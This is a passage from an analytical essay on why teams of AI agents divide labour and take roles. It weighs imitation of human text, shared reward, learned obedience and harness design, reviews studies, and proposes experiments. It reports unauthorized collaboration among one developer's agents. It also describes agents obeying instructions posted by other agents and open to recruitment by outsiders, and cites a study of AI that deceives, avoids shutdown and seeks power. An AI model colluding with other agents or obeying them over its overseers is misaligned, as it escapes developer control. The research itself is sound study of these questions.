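Here $\rho_i$ is agent $i$'s own reward, $\bar{\rho}$ is the team's average reward, and $\tau$ is team spirit, a setting that runs from 0 (each agent gets only its own reward) to 1 (all rewards are shared equally). In the invented case, an agent that keeps working on its own problem expects 0.1 at any level of team spirit. An agent that gives up its own chance expects $0.32\tau$, because 1.6 successes among five agents average 0.32. Giving up its chance therefore has the higher expected reward once $\tau$ exceeds about 0.31, well short of full sharing.

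An agent trained with a shared reward may keep helping others when the reward is no longer shared, because it has acquired a habit and doesn't recalculate whether helping still raises its reward. The main appeal of this explanation is that it can account for such help. An agent that pursued only a high score might cheat on its own task, but it would have no reason to lower its score to help an agent with which it shared no reward.

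*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) similarly attributes unauthorized collaboration among OpenAI's agents to "generalization from multi-agent training", and mentions that some training samples let models delegate work to other agents. But delegating work is different from sharing a reward. A helper that only returns a result to its orchestrator has no score of its own to sacrifice, so this training would explain why helpers let other agents use them, but not why an agent with its own exam would give up its score.

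*Liquid intelligence*, an online essay about the incident, objects that a model trained for teamwork should cooperate more with its copies in a public goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a common pot. In the writer's small test, OpenAI's model Sol behaved almost the same as the older GPT-4.1-nano. This is weak evidence because the essay gives no figures and contradicts itself about what an earlier study of such games found, and because a public goods game doesn't involve a problem too hard to solve alone. The essay suggests instead that agents have no firm boundary between themselves and others, so they take in another agent's text as part of their own plan. That might be a fifth explanation, but in practice it would look a lot like obedience.

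### Obedience learned as a helper

If developers reward an orchestrator's helpers when the whole job succeeds, a helper can do well by carrying out its assignment and may gain little by working out how its part fits into the whole. Training could remove that extra effort and leave the helper with a simpler habit of following instructions in the messages it encounters.

An agent with this habit would treat posts on a message board as assignments. It might even give up its own score because a post told it to, although it had never shared a reward with its peers and wasn't considering what was good for them. Ants similarly follow chemical trails left by other ants without any idea of the colony's welfare, and some parasites exploit them by producing the right signals. An outsider should be able to recruit obedient agents just as easily.

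This explanation depends on how developers train the helpers, and published schemes differ. Some reward helpers for the orchestrator's result, but Kimi K2.5's does not. A weaker version of the explanation requires only ordinary fine-tuning on requests. Anthropic points out that most applications test models on following instructions, so models get little experience with senders who want to exploit them.

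But models don't trust every message equally. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made a series of decisions based on reports from four scouts, without being warned that one of them lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. A model that can learn to discount a liar's reports may also be able to learn whose orders to ignore, although believing a report isn't the same as obeying an order.

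Shared reward and learned obedience can both explain why an agent sacrifices its own score when a coordinator asks. An agent shaped by shared reward should respond to its own estimate of the benefit to the group, while an obedient agent should respond to how directly and insistently someone asks. An experimenter could vary the benefit and the request separately. If an agent gives up its score when this would clearly help and nobody has asked, that rules out obedience as the reason, whereas a plainly useless sacrifice made on request rules out concern for the group's total.

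### Roles written by the developer

Sometimes agents take on roles because the software assigns them. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic specified by hand which agents in Claude Research would search and which would handle citations, and the prompt set how many agents to start. Anthropic describes its subagents as having distinct tools and prompts. For the coding product Claude Code, Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* lists a team lead that creates the team and coordinates its work, teammates that can claim tasks for themselves, a shared task list and a mailbox. An agent that calls itself the team lead in this setting is describing the role the software gave it.

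Tools can create roles even when the prompt names none. If only one agent can start others, it will end up in charge of them. If an agent can search but can't edit files, it will mostly do research. If an experimenter removes the word "manager" from the prompt but leaves these permissions in place, nearly all of the hierarchy will remain.

However, the harness can't fully explain role-taking. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours, under three prompts. One only told the agents to form teams and work together, a second described which types of team to form, and a third made one agent the CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and the games were all bad.

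The choice of model mattered much more. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their code accepted into the shared project, but mainly because each kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 agents also got their code accepted while working on files that others had written. These results measure how well the groups worked and don't show who gave orders, so the CEO prompt could still have produced a hierarchy that had no effect on the game. They do show that agents in the same harness work together differently depending on the model.

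Epoch AI expected developers to abandon hard-coded roles and train models to organise themselves. Where they have done so, roles that developers once wrote into the prompt could now come from multi-agent training. Findings about older agents may therefore not hold for newer ones.

### Division of labour without human text

Researchers saw agents divide labour before building teams out of language models. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents learned without human text or demonstrations. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters, and each hider would often fetch its own box.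 Later they learned to lock boxes in place so that seekers couldn't use them. Teams of two hiders locked 25 percent more boxes than a hider on its own, and teams of three locked 36 percent more.

The agents were all copies of a single network, but they could divide the work because they saw the world from different positions. So imitation isn't the only possible explanation when copies do different things. There was little role-taking in the strict sense, though, because every hider fetched and locked boxes and none had a distinct function.

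OpenAI's Dota 2 agents came closer to having roles. Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five, in which each player controls a character with its own abilities. OpenAI (2018) reported that the agents started from random parameters, did not learn from recordings of human games and had no channel for talking to each other. They learned to give up the safer part of their own side of the map to contest the enemy's. Professional players had adopted this tactic only in the previous few years, and one commentator said it had taken him eight years of play to learn about it. The agents also gave a lot of early gold and experience to the characters in supporting roles, which human teams usually don't do.

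People still influenced these agents in many ways. OpenAI rewarded things that players generally consider good, such as gaining gold, and wrote scripts to decide which items the agents bought. During training, it assigned characters to random parts of the map and penalised them for leaving. Dota 2's designers had also given the characters different abilities, so each character suits some roles better than others. When OpenAI removed the rewards for things like gaining gold in a small test, the agents took much longer to learn, but they still consistently beat a scripted opponent and coordinated fights near the end of the game.

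The agents could also appear selfless. OpenAI later quoted Sheever, who had played alongside them, as saying of one character, "my Viper gave his life for me". She suggested that it had believed in her. An agent trained with a shared reward can make the same move without believing in its teammate.

Other researchers deliberately tried to make roles appear. *ROMA* (2020), which calls itself a first attempt at learning roles with deep reinforcement learning, encouraged agents to specialise in sub-tasks that the system detected automatically, so it is poor evidence that roles appear unprompted. It left roles in hierarchical organisations for future work. *RODE* (2020) cites ants and bees, as well as humans, as natural systems with emergent roles. The closest case for hierarchy is *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which draws on a large literature about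 animals, from house sparrows to elephants. But a sparrow can give way to another at the feeder without being assigned any work, so a pecking order isn't yet the kind of hierarchy that matters for agent teams, where some members assign work to others.

Mao and Perrault ran the most relevant experiment for language models. They put seven agents in a game called Cleanup, where apples grow only if the river stays clean enough. The game rewards an agent for eating apples but not for cleaning, while the training rewarded all seven for the total number of apples eaten. Without further training, their small language model earned no reward. Nobody told any agent that it was a cleaner, but after training, three agents cleaned and ate no apples, three ate about 57 to 60 each, and one hardly moved.

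Each agent had its own small set of trainable parameters, called an adapter. When all seven agents shared a single adapter, the team averaged 0.1 apples per game, compared with about 93 for the full method. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, shared parameters worked well. One possible reason is that the hiders could tell what to do from where they stood, while cleaners and eaters needed lasting differences that didn't come from their surroundings.

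The harness also affected whether roles formed. The successful agents chose from a menu of feasible actions, such as cleaning a particular patch of dirt. When the agents instead had to write out their actions in a structured format, all seven ate apples and no stable roles appeared, even though each agent still had its own adapter.

Mao and Perrault checked the split between cleaners and eaters in only one training run, and their models had at most about 4 billion parameters. The models had also been pretrained on human text, like other language models. But they had no working division of labour in this game after pretraining, and developed one when trained with a shared reward.

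These cases show that agents can divide labour, and in the Cleanup game take distinct roles, without reenacting a human team. Imitation is therefore not necessary, but it may still contribute in language models. Hide-and-seek agents started with no learned behaviour and needed millions of games to find strategies that worked. A language model's parameters stay fixed during an ordinary run, yet the 45 agents that Anthropic asked to look for software vulnerabilities came to specialise within a single run. Their ability to do so must have come from pretraining, post-training or both, and we can't tell which from experiments with other kinds of agent.

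### What each explanation predicts

The table below compares what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for role-taking. "Shared reward" means multi-agent training with a shared reward, and "learned obedience" means a habit of obeying that agents may pick up from being trained as helpers.

| Test | Imitation | Usefulness | Shared reward | Learned obedience | Prompt or harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
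| Teams of base models | Roles appear if the context reads like a workplace | Roles appear only if the model can plan well enough | Few roles and no costly sacrifice | Little steady compliance | Only the roles that the setup imposes |
| Workplace words replaced by neutral ones | Role-taking weakens | No change | Little change if training used varied wording | No change if messages still read as instructions | No change if the same duties and permissions remain |
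| Task structure changed, wording kept | Roles persist even where they no longer help | Roles change to suit the task | Roles follow what earned reward on similar tasks | Agents still do what messages ask | Assigned roles stay the same |
| Multi-agent training removed | Roles mostly remain | Roles remain | Sacrifice and trained coordination disappear | Obedience to other agents weakens | Assigned roles remain |
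| Organisational text removed from the corpus | Roles weaken or look less human | Little change | Little change after enough training | Little change | Roles remain if the prompt spells out the duties |
| Useless human habits, such as titles and deference to seniority | Common | Absent | Rare, because they waste effort | Only on request | Only if the developer wrote them in |
| Forms of organisation with no human precedent | Rare | Common where they save work | Common where training rewarded them | Only if a coordinator asks for them | Only if the developer designed them |

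Neutral wording may not remove all the workplace cues, because a thread in which Agent 3 claims item 12 and Agent 7 approves it still has the structure of an office exchange. If the roles persist, imitation could still explain them, since that structure may have been enough of a cue. A more informative test would change the wording in both directions, for example by presenting the same task once as a company project and once as a set of separate puzzles, with the same tools and reward.

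Mao and Perrault's study is a good model for experiments that change the task while keeping the wording. They trained pairs of agents to cook in two versions of the same game. In one kitchen, each cook could reach everything needed to make soup, and the trained pair did not cooperate. One agent did nearly all the work while the other chose to wait 72 percent of the time. In the other kitchen, neither cook could finish a soup without passing ingredients over the counter. The trained pair delivered about 7.6 soups per game there, and neither agent could deliver any alone. The agents cooperated only when the kitchen required it, as the usefulness and shared-reward explanations would both predict. Agents imitating a restaurant kitchen would probably have divided the work in both versions.

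Outsiders can't run the test that removes multi-agent training. OpenAI's agents cooperated closely in July, and the teamwork in Anthropic's game-building swarms was clumsier, but this difference doesn't show that only OpenAI's models had such training. Neither company has disclosed enough to support that conclusion, and the two groups also had different tasks, prompts and reasons to cooperate. A developer could run a much better test by comparing saved versions of one model from before and after multi-agent training.

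The best test of imitation is whether agents adopt human habits that don't help the team. OpenAI's Dota 2 agents arrived at a professional tactic on their own, presumably because it wins, and a team of language models that assigns one owner to each file may also have found something that works. If agents deferred to whichever of them joined first, and that agent knew no more than the others, it would be much harder to explain the habit by its usefulness.

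### Could the imitation account be wrong?

The most serious objection to the imitation account is still that it fits any outcome. Agents that obey their coordinator can be described as imitating loyal employees, and agents that overthrow it as imitating rebels, so the account doesn't explain why agents do one rather than the other.

The reply has to rest on how often an action follows a given kind of scene in the training text. One story about a mutiny doesn't make mutiny a likely continuation of a thread about a broken login page. Under the imitation account, agents act on the scene that their context suggests, so we should be able to use the account to predict which actions are likely in which scenes.

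Researchers could test the imitation account with a base model, which can estimate what usually follows in human writing. They could give it a thread that ends with a leader's order and sample a thousand continuations. Suppose the other characters obey in 800 of them, but in only 500 when the researchers change one detail that makes no difference to the task, such as whether the leader broke an earlier promise. If the imitation account is right, the same change should also make trained agents noticeably less obedient.

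The imitation account predicts the direction of the change more reliably than the exact proportions, because post-training makes some characters more likely than others. A helpful assistant, for example, probably rebels less than the average character in fiction. If the agents obeyed 99 percent of the time whatever the leader had done, the imitation account would have failed the test, and learned obedience would seem a much better explanation.

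Other predictions of the imitation explanation could be just as specific and made in advance. Agents should defer more to a colleague described as senior, even if they can see that all of them are copies of the same model. They should name an owner before work starts, even when they could easily try several solutions at once and keep the best. They should also be slow to adopt arrangements that suit copies but have no human precedent, such as having fifty agents attempt the same decision and deleting the forty-nine whose attempts weren't chosen. Someone who makes these predictions and then finds the opposite can't defend the explanation by citing an unusual story in the training text that fits the result.

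The rival explanations are also hard to test unless they come with specific predictions. Someone who thinks agents take on roles because roles are useful can find a purpose for almost any habit, since newcomers can use even an empty title to work out whom to ask. Someone who credits shared reward can suppose that a company used whichever training environment would have produced the behaviour, and outsiders usually can't check. Proponents of usefulness should therefore state beforehand what an arrangement saves, and proponents of shared reward should state which training would produce it.

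### Reward working on a human repertoire

The causes can also work together. Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that a model produces, and at first this is behaviour that pretraining made likely. A model could first learn ways to organise a team by imitating human text, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen the ones that earn reward.

When Mao and Perrault trained their model in the Cleanup game without the menu, the result depended heavily on how the model behaved at the start. Before training, it chose the action for firing its cleaning beam 95.8 percent of the time, often at empty sand, and never turned to face the dirt. Mao and Perrault think it was attracted to the action because the name suggested cleaning. Reinforcement learning slightly strengthened this existing association, raising the figure to 98.4 percent. The model earned no reward because it never tried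 the turn that would have let it succeed.

There is a simple formula for selection from a repertoire. Developers often reward a model while penalising it for moving too far from where it started. Under one standard form of this penalty, the best the model can do is to choose arrangement $a$ with probability

$$P_{\text{new}}(a) \propto P_{\text{old}}(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta},$$

where $R(a)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. An arrangement that starts with zero probability stays there however well it would have worked.

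In an invented example, a team can let everyone edit at once, put one agent in charge, or hold an auction for each step. The auction earns the most, but teams that work this way rarely appear in the model's training text.

| Arrangement | Probability before training | Reward | After training, $\beta = 0.2$ | After training, $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone edits | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 | Below 0.001 |
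| One agent in charge | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Auction for each step | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.86 |

With the stronger penalty, the team usually ends up with a leader, although the auction would have earned more. Leadership was already familiar from human text, and reward then made it dominant. With the weaker penalty, reward largely overrides the human starting point and the team adopts the auction. If companies train their agents with more and more reinforcement learning, the agents' organisations might gradually become less human, even if the imitation account was right about earlier models.

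The combination also makes it hard to say how much of a behaviour is due to imitation. With $\beta = 0.2$, removing the reinforcement learning would lower the probability of having a leader from 0.69 to 0.45, a drop of 0.24. Suppose developers instead removed most of the text about leaders, so that before reinforcement learning the probability of having a leader was 0.01 and the probability of letting everyone edit was 0.94. The same training would then raise the probability of having a leader to only about 0.04, which is 0.65 below the original. The two drops add up to 0.89, more than the original 0.69, so they can't be shares of a single total, and it would not be meaningful to say that role-taking is, for example, 70 percent imitation. Researchers can still measure what happens when either cause is missing.

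## Evidence from base models and from changes to the training text

Experimenters can rule out the effects of reinforcement learning by testing a base model, which has never been rewarded for working with other models or trained as a helper. If copies of a base model settle into roles that the harness doesn't impose, the roles must come from what the model learned by predicting text. This makes base models the cleanest test of the imitation account. However, a base model might have learned enough about planning from text to divide the work because it helps with the task, without imitating human teams. A good test therefore also needs tasks where dividing the work is pointless.

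The training text is no longer purely human, though. It can include posts by people and chatbots about earlier AI systems, as well as material about agents that developers add on purpose. *APTBench* (2025), which tests how well base models might serve as agents, compares two models of nearly the same size, GLM-4.5-Air and Llama 4 Scout, and attributes the gap in their performance mainly to whether their developers had tailored the pretraining data to agents. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) describes AgentFounder-30B-Base, which acquires agent behaviour before any post-training. If copies of that model divided up a job, they might be imitating earlier agents that had learned to divide work by being trained on a shared reward.

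Filtering the corpus helps to some extent. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used a blocklist to remove text about AI and about menacing non-human characters such as HAL 9000, which flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data. But a blocklist can't catch an essay that a chatbot wrote and a person posted under their own name. An older base model would have been trained on fewer such essays, but it would also be worse at long tasks, so the models trained on the least chatbot-written text may also be the least able to work as a team.

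### Base models as simulators of people

If pretraining teaches a model how people behave at work, the model should at least be good at predicting people. Base models are better at this than the assistants developers make from them. In the dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that a base model contains a "mixture of voices" and that researchers who ask an assistant to play a person are using the wrong kind of model.

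Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They took conversations from five collections, removed a human-written turn, and had each model write eight replacements. Three collections came from Reddit and from people's chats with AI systems. The other two, MultiWOZ and DialOp, are the closest to teamwork because they contain conversations between two people working on a task together.

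The base models assigned the real human turns about the same probability as their own writing. The instruction-tuned models assigned high probability to their own writing and much lower probability to the human turns. In MultiWOZ, Kang also labelled each turn by its function, such as asking for something or supplying it, and compared sequences of up to three functions. The base models' sequences were closer to the human ones than the instruction-tuned models' sequences were. This is modest evidence that base models have learned workplace scripts, since a script largely consists of who does what and in what order.

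However, the base models were only given the dialogue to continue, while the others were also told to simulate a user, so the instruction may explain some of the difference. A person had also written everything before the missing turn. A model that can supply one good turn in a human conversation may still fail to follow the conversation when copies of itself write all of it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models can wander off topic and lose track of a speaker's state of mind over long contexts.

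Psychology experiments show a similar difference between base and post-trained models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) collected transcripts from 208,021 participants and measured how much probability models gave to each person's actual responses. Base models nearly always predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions did. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. The drop has grown from 0.02 in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although newer base models predict people better than older ones.

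These losses are small by the standards of psychology, which suggests that post-training preserves most of a model's knowledge of people. But the growing gap is consistent with the worry that more post-training will make agents less humanlike. The experiments covered tasks that people do alone, such as judging whether a string of letters is a word, so post-training could affect teamwork much more or much less.

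Kang's dissertation comes closer to testing relations between people. He gave base models long first-person life stories and had them play the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another. The models favoured members of their own political party, as human players had in earlier studies. This suggests that a social relation in the text can change how a base model treats someone, although keeping to a role for a whole project requires much more than favouring an ally once.

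### The professionals near the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the Assistant with other characters by measuring the internal activity of three models. They told each model to play 275 characters, from reviewer to ghost, and asked every character the same 240 questions. They averaged the activity over each character's answers to get a direction for that character, then calculated the main ways in which these directions differed.

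In all three models, the characters differed most along a range from ones such as bards and ghosts to ones such as evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was very close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues call the direction that separates the Assistant from the average of the other characters the Assistant Axis. When they pushed Qwen 3 32B away from the Assistant along this axis and asked its name while it played a debugger, it identified itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience, instead of as Qwen.

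They also tested whether the axis existed before post-training. When the base version of Gemma 2 27B was given answers written by the post-trained version, it distinguished the characters in nearly the same way. They then used the axis from post-trained models to push two base models towards the Assistant while the base models completed phrases such as "My job is to". The base models wrote more often as therapists and consultants, and less often about a religious purpose. Post-training therefore seems to have built the Assistant largely from helpful human characters that the base models could already represent.

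In the post-trained Qwen model, the characters most similar to the Assistant also included a facilitator, a collaborator and a moderator, who all work with groups. An Assistant that resembles them might bring some of their habits to a team. But a prompt told the model which character to play, and each character answered questions alone. The study therefore shows that the model can represent a reviewer, but not that an agent would start reviewing its colleagues' code when the code needed it.

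A finding from the Qwen and Llama models also complicates the imitation account. The second-largest difference in these models ran from collective beings, such as a swarm or a hive, to individuals, such as a teenager or a procrastinator. An agent among hundreds of copies might become more like a hive than an employee, though either behavior would come from the pretraining text. Researchers could test this by measuring where agents fall along this direction as their team grows.

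### How much post-training adds

Another method compares the concepts inside a base model and its post-trained version. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, did this for Gemma 2 2B with a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for both models. A feature is roughly a concept that is active in some texts and not in others. Each feature has a vector in each model. If its vector in the base model has zero length, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

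The usual way of training a crosscoder overstates the number of new features, because it can shrink the base model's direction for a feature to zero even when the base model uses the concept. After Minder and colleagues corrected for this, the features that remained specific to the chat model responded to things such as harmful requests, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings. Marks and colleagues report that these features make up under 1 percent of the total, and they count the extensive reuse of base model features as evidence that the Assistant draws on concepts from pretraining.

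A small set of features can have a large effect, so the figure doesn't show that post-training does little. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features that seemed most specific to the chat model and added the more specific half to the base model's activity. This closed about 50 percent of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first few tokens of a reply, while adding the less specific half closed 6 percent. The dictionary also missed much of the difference between the models over a full reply, and the method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations.

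Marks and colleagues caution that concepts learned from human text may be easier for researchers to interpret than concepts learned in post-training. If so, researchers will find more reuse than there is.

About 40 percent of the chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B were active mainly on the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. This may matter for teams because the harness, the software that runs an agent, determines where a colleague's message appears. If an agent complies with a message in a user's turn but ignores the same words in a file, its training as a helper would explain the compliance better than imitation of human teamwork would. But Gemma 2 2B is a small chat model, and nobody looked for features related to assigning or accepting work.

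### A coin flip that should be fair

Marks and colleagues also ran a test in which a base model and its post-trained version behave very differently. In the test's text, a person will flip a coin and give the model one task for heads and another for tails. In one example, heads means calculating the probability that two dice add up to 7, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result, and the model continues it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent.

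The experiment used 50 such texts, built from five tasks the model prefers and five it avoids, and swapped which task went with heads. The post-trained model consistently gave more probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task, while the base model typically stayed near 50 percent. Since both models read the same words, the bias must come from post-training.

The result counts against the idea that a post-trained model only predicts text, because a coin flip in a story should not favour the Assistant. The bias also appeared in the person's part of the conversation, where the model was not writing as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, that the model may have learned to tell stories that turn out in the Assistant's favour, or that the model itself may have acquired preferences.

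Any of these could affect a team. An agent predicting what a colleague will do might expect the colleague to want what the Assistant wants, and so treat an agreement as settled before anyone has agreed. This is speculation, since the test involved no other agents and no division of work, but its design would be useful for studying teams. An experimenter could give a base model and its post-trained version the same thread, ask each to predict who will take the next job, and swap the names to check that the predictions depend on the roles rather than the names.

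### What happens when the training text changes

Comparing a base model with an assistant shows what post-training changes, but not which training text produced the behavior the base model already had. Finding that out requires changing the text and training the model again. Tice and colleagues did this with text about AI systems, and their experiment comes closest to a causal test of the imitation account.

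They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each: one on ordinary text, one on the filtered text described above, and two on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. In one set of documents, AI systems deceived people, avoided shutdown or acquired power. In the other, they faced the same choices and behaved well. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

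Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the assistant designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the assistant's own values. The invented text included documents matching 2,671 of the scenarios. Another 1,503 scenarios came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before post-training.

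| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The good stories had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to scenarios that the documents had not described, while the small effect of the bad stories did not. Filtering is the most relevant comparison for ordinary models, because the other two corpora contained thousands of documents written around each test scenario, which no natural corpus does.

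All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference tuning. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the good stories chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model trained on the bad stories also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. Bad stories led to worse assistants only when they came late in training, though Marks and colleagues summarise the study without this condition.

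A model can therefore adopt behavior that it has only read about, and the effect can persist through some post-training. But the post-training did not include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which is a large part of how developers make agents. Each condition also had only one training run. The models only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than acting over many steps. The stories were also about AI systems, whereas the imitation account requires an AI agent to adopt the behavior of human colleagues.

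Two other projects suggest that human records can change how a model behaves. *OdysSim* (2026) describes further training of a base Qwen3 model on 21.4 million interactions, followed by reinforcement learning and other steps. The resulting model ranked first or joint first on 8 of 23 tasks that involve simulating people, with the largest gains on social ones. Because of the later steps, these results can't be attributed to the text alone. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on records of psychology experiments, and found that it predicted people's behavior better by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments it had not seen. In both cases, however, the developers wanted a model that simulates people. An agent trained to finish software projects may not pick up human habits in the same way.

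### The same experiment with text about organisations

Removing every description of human teamwork from a corpus would be very difficult, because managers and meetings appear in novels, news reports and code repositories. A model trained without any of these texts would be worse at many tasks besides teamwork. If its agents then failed to form a team, nobody could tell whether they lacked examples to imitate or were just less capable.

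A better test would add text describing a custom that doesn't help anyone. Researchers could write a large set of documents about teams in which the member who joined first has the final say, then make a second set by changing "first" to "last" and adjusting the details. They would train one copy of a base model on each set, so both copies would get the same amount of text about meetings, deadlines and giving way to a colleague.

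After identical post-training, each model would run teams of four agents that all have the same information, in kinds of work that the documents never mention. The measure is the difference

$$\Delta = P(\text{defer to first} \mid \text{"first" text}) - P(\text{defer to first} \mid \text{"last" text}).$$

If agents trained on one set defer to the first member in 60 percent of disagreements and agents trained on the other do so in 35 percent, $\Delta$ is 0.25. The imitation account predicts a positive $\Delta$, while the rival explanations predict a $\Delta$ of about zero, because neither custom saves work and both models have the same reward, training as helpers and harness.

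Half of the documents in each set should describe people and half should describe AI agents, and researchers should train separate models on each half. If only the documents about AI agents change what the models do, then agents imitate AI characters, which would be evidence against the claim that they imitate human teams. Researchers could also give some of the models multi-agent training to see how much it takes to remove the custom.

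The experiment would take a manageable amount of computing. Each of the main training runs by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, but they got most of the benefit by adding the good stories only in the last 1 percent of base-model training. Researchers could therefore start from an existing, more capable base model, which they would need because models with 6.9 billion parameters can't do long tasks with tools. A positive $\Delta$ would show that agents can pick up a custom from text, but not how much of their present behaviour comes from their existing training text.

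### A team of base models

No published study appears to run base models as a group, or to have them continue workplace transcripts with several speakers and check whether roles form. The closest work uses other models or assigns the roles. *You need to MIMIC to get FAME* (2025) presents 500 English and 300 German meetings written by language models, but the researchers assigned the participants' roles at random. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) tests groups with a plain prompt, with personas, and with a prompt about other agents' thinking, but its models include Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has had post-training.

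In the missing experiment, four copies of a base model would each write for one speaker in a shared thread, with the same tools and a random order of turns. This would take fairly few resources. Having a single copy write all four parts would be easier to set up, but that copy would then control the whole conversation. The FAME project made a similar comparison between several models that each had limited knowledge and one model that wrote entire meetings.

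Base models often produce text that a harness can't use. Kang and colleagues address this with "tandem models", in which a base model generates several replies and an instruction-tuned model picks one without rewriting it. For a test of imitation, a simple program should pick the reply instead, rejecting only those in the wrong format. An instruction-tuned model might pick polite and cooperative replies more often, which would bring the effects of post-training back into the experiment.

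The experimenters would vary three things:

- **The setting.** The thread opens either as a company's work chat or as a forum for people solving separate puzzles, with the same information in both.
- **The task.** In one version, four agents can finish sooner by splitting the work. In the other, each step depends on the last, so splitting it saves nothing.
- **The model.** The base model and its post-trained version each continue the same plain text, and the post-trained version also runs in its usual chat format.

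People who don't know the condition would label each message by its function. One way to measure how far the agents differ is the mutual information between agent $a$ and function $f$,

$$I = \sum_{a,f} p(a,f)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,f)}{p(a)\,p(f)}.$$

If all four agents divide their messages among the functions in the same proportions, $I$ is 0. If each has one function to itself and they post equally often, $I$ is 2 bits. If each spends 70 percent of its messages on its own function and 10 percent on each of the other three, $I$ is about 0.64 bits. Agents in short threads will differ somewhat by chance, so the experimenters should shuffle the agents' names many times and see how often $I$ is as high in the shuffled threads. They would also check that the roles last through the thread, and count completed assignments to detect hierarchy.

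Researchers should choose these measures beforehand, because the choice can determine the result. For some of the groups in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, one test gave no evidence of emergence ($p = 1$), while another gave evidence of it under the plain prompt ($p = 0.011$).

If the imitation account is right, the base model's agents should take more distinct roles in the work chat than in the puzzle forum, even when splitting the work saves nothing. If they divide work because it is useful, the task alone should determine how they divide it. If agents learn obedience from being trained as helpers, compliance should rise sharply in the post-trained version, especially in chat format. Testing the shared-reward explanation would also require a version of the model saved after multi-agent training. All four agents have the same tools and instructions, so the harness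 gives them no reason to take different roles.

A base model could also keep the roles stable by copying the pattern already in the thread. To check for this, experimenters should start some threads with an equally regular arrangement that people don't use, such as giving the next decision to whoever wrote the shortest message. If the agents continue this as faithfully as they continue a code review, copying from the context is enough to explain the stability, and the model needn't have learned the roles in pretraining.

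A base model's failure to form roles would be hard to interpret, because the model may have no workplace scripts or may be too weak to follow a long thread. Experimenters could investigate by showing it real project discussions and asking it to predict who acts next. If it predicts this well but forms no roles in a work chat, that would be strong evidence against the imitation account. If it does form roles, experimenters would still have to show that trained agents respond to the same cues.

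## Evidence from persona prompts and job titles

An experimenter can change an agent's name, gender or job title without changing its task. People respond to such labels even when the labels carry no information about ability. If agents take on roles by imitating human teamwork, they should respond the same way, even when doing so is a mistake.

The agents' mistakes are the most useful evidence of imitation, because agents that elect their most competent member may have worked out that this would help. In most of the experiments, however, researchers told the model to play a particular person, so a model that behaves like that person is following instructions. These studies therefore measure how well models can imitate group members more than whether agents do so without being told to.

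### Electing a leader

Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) ran the closest available test of whether models reproduce a human hierarchy in *To Mask or to Mirror*. They recruited 748 people for Lost at Sea, a survival exercise from social psychology, and put them in groups of four, half of them men. In 88 groups, members saw one another's names, pronouns and self-made avatars. In the other 99, they saw only animal aliases such as Bear or Cat.

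Each group discussed the problem, and then every member rated their own willingness to lead from 0 to 10. The two most willing became candidates, and the group chose between them in a ranked vote. The leader's score on a survival task counted towards everyone's pay. Everyone also did the task alone, so the researchers could tell who would have been the best leader and calculate what each group lost by its choice:

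$$\Delta_g = S_{\text{best}} - S_{\text{elected}}.$$

A group may fail to elect its best member because that member isn't willing enough to become a candidate (self-exclusion) or because they stand and lose the vote (peer-exclusion).

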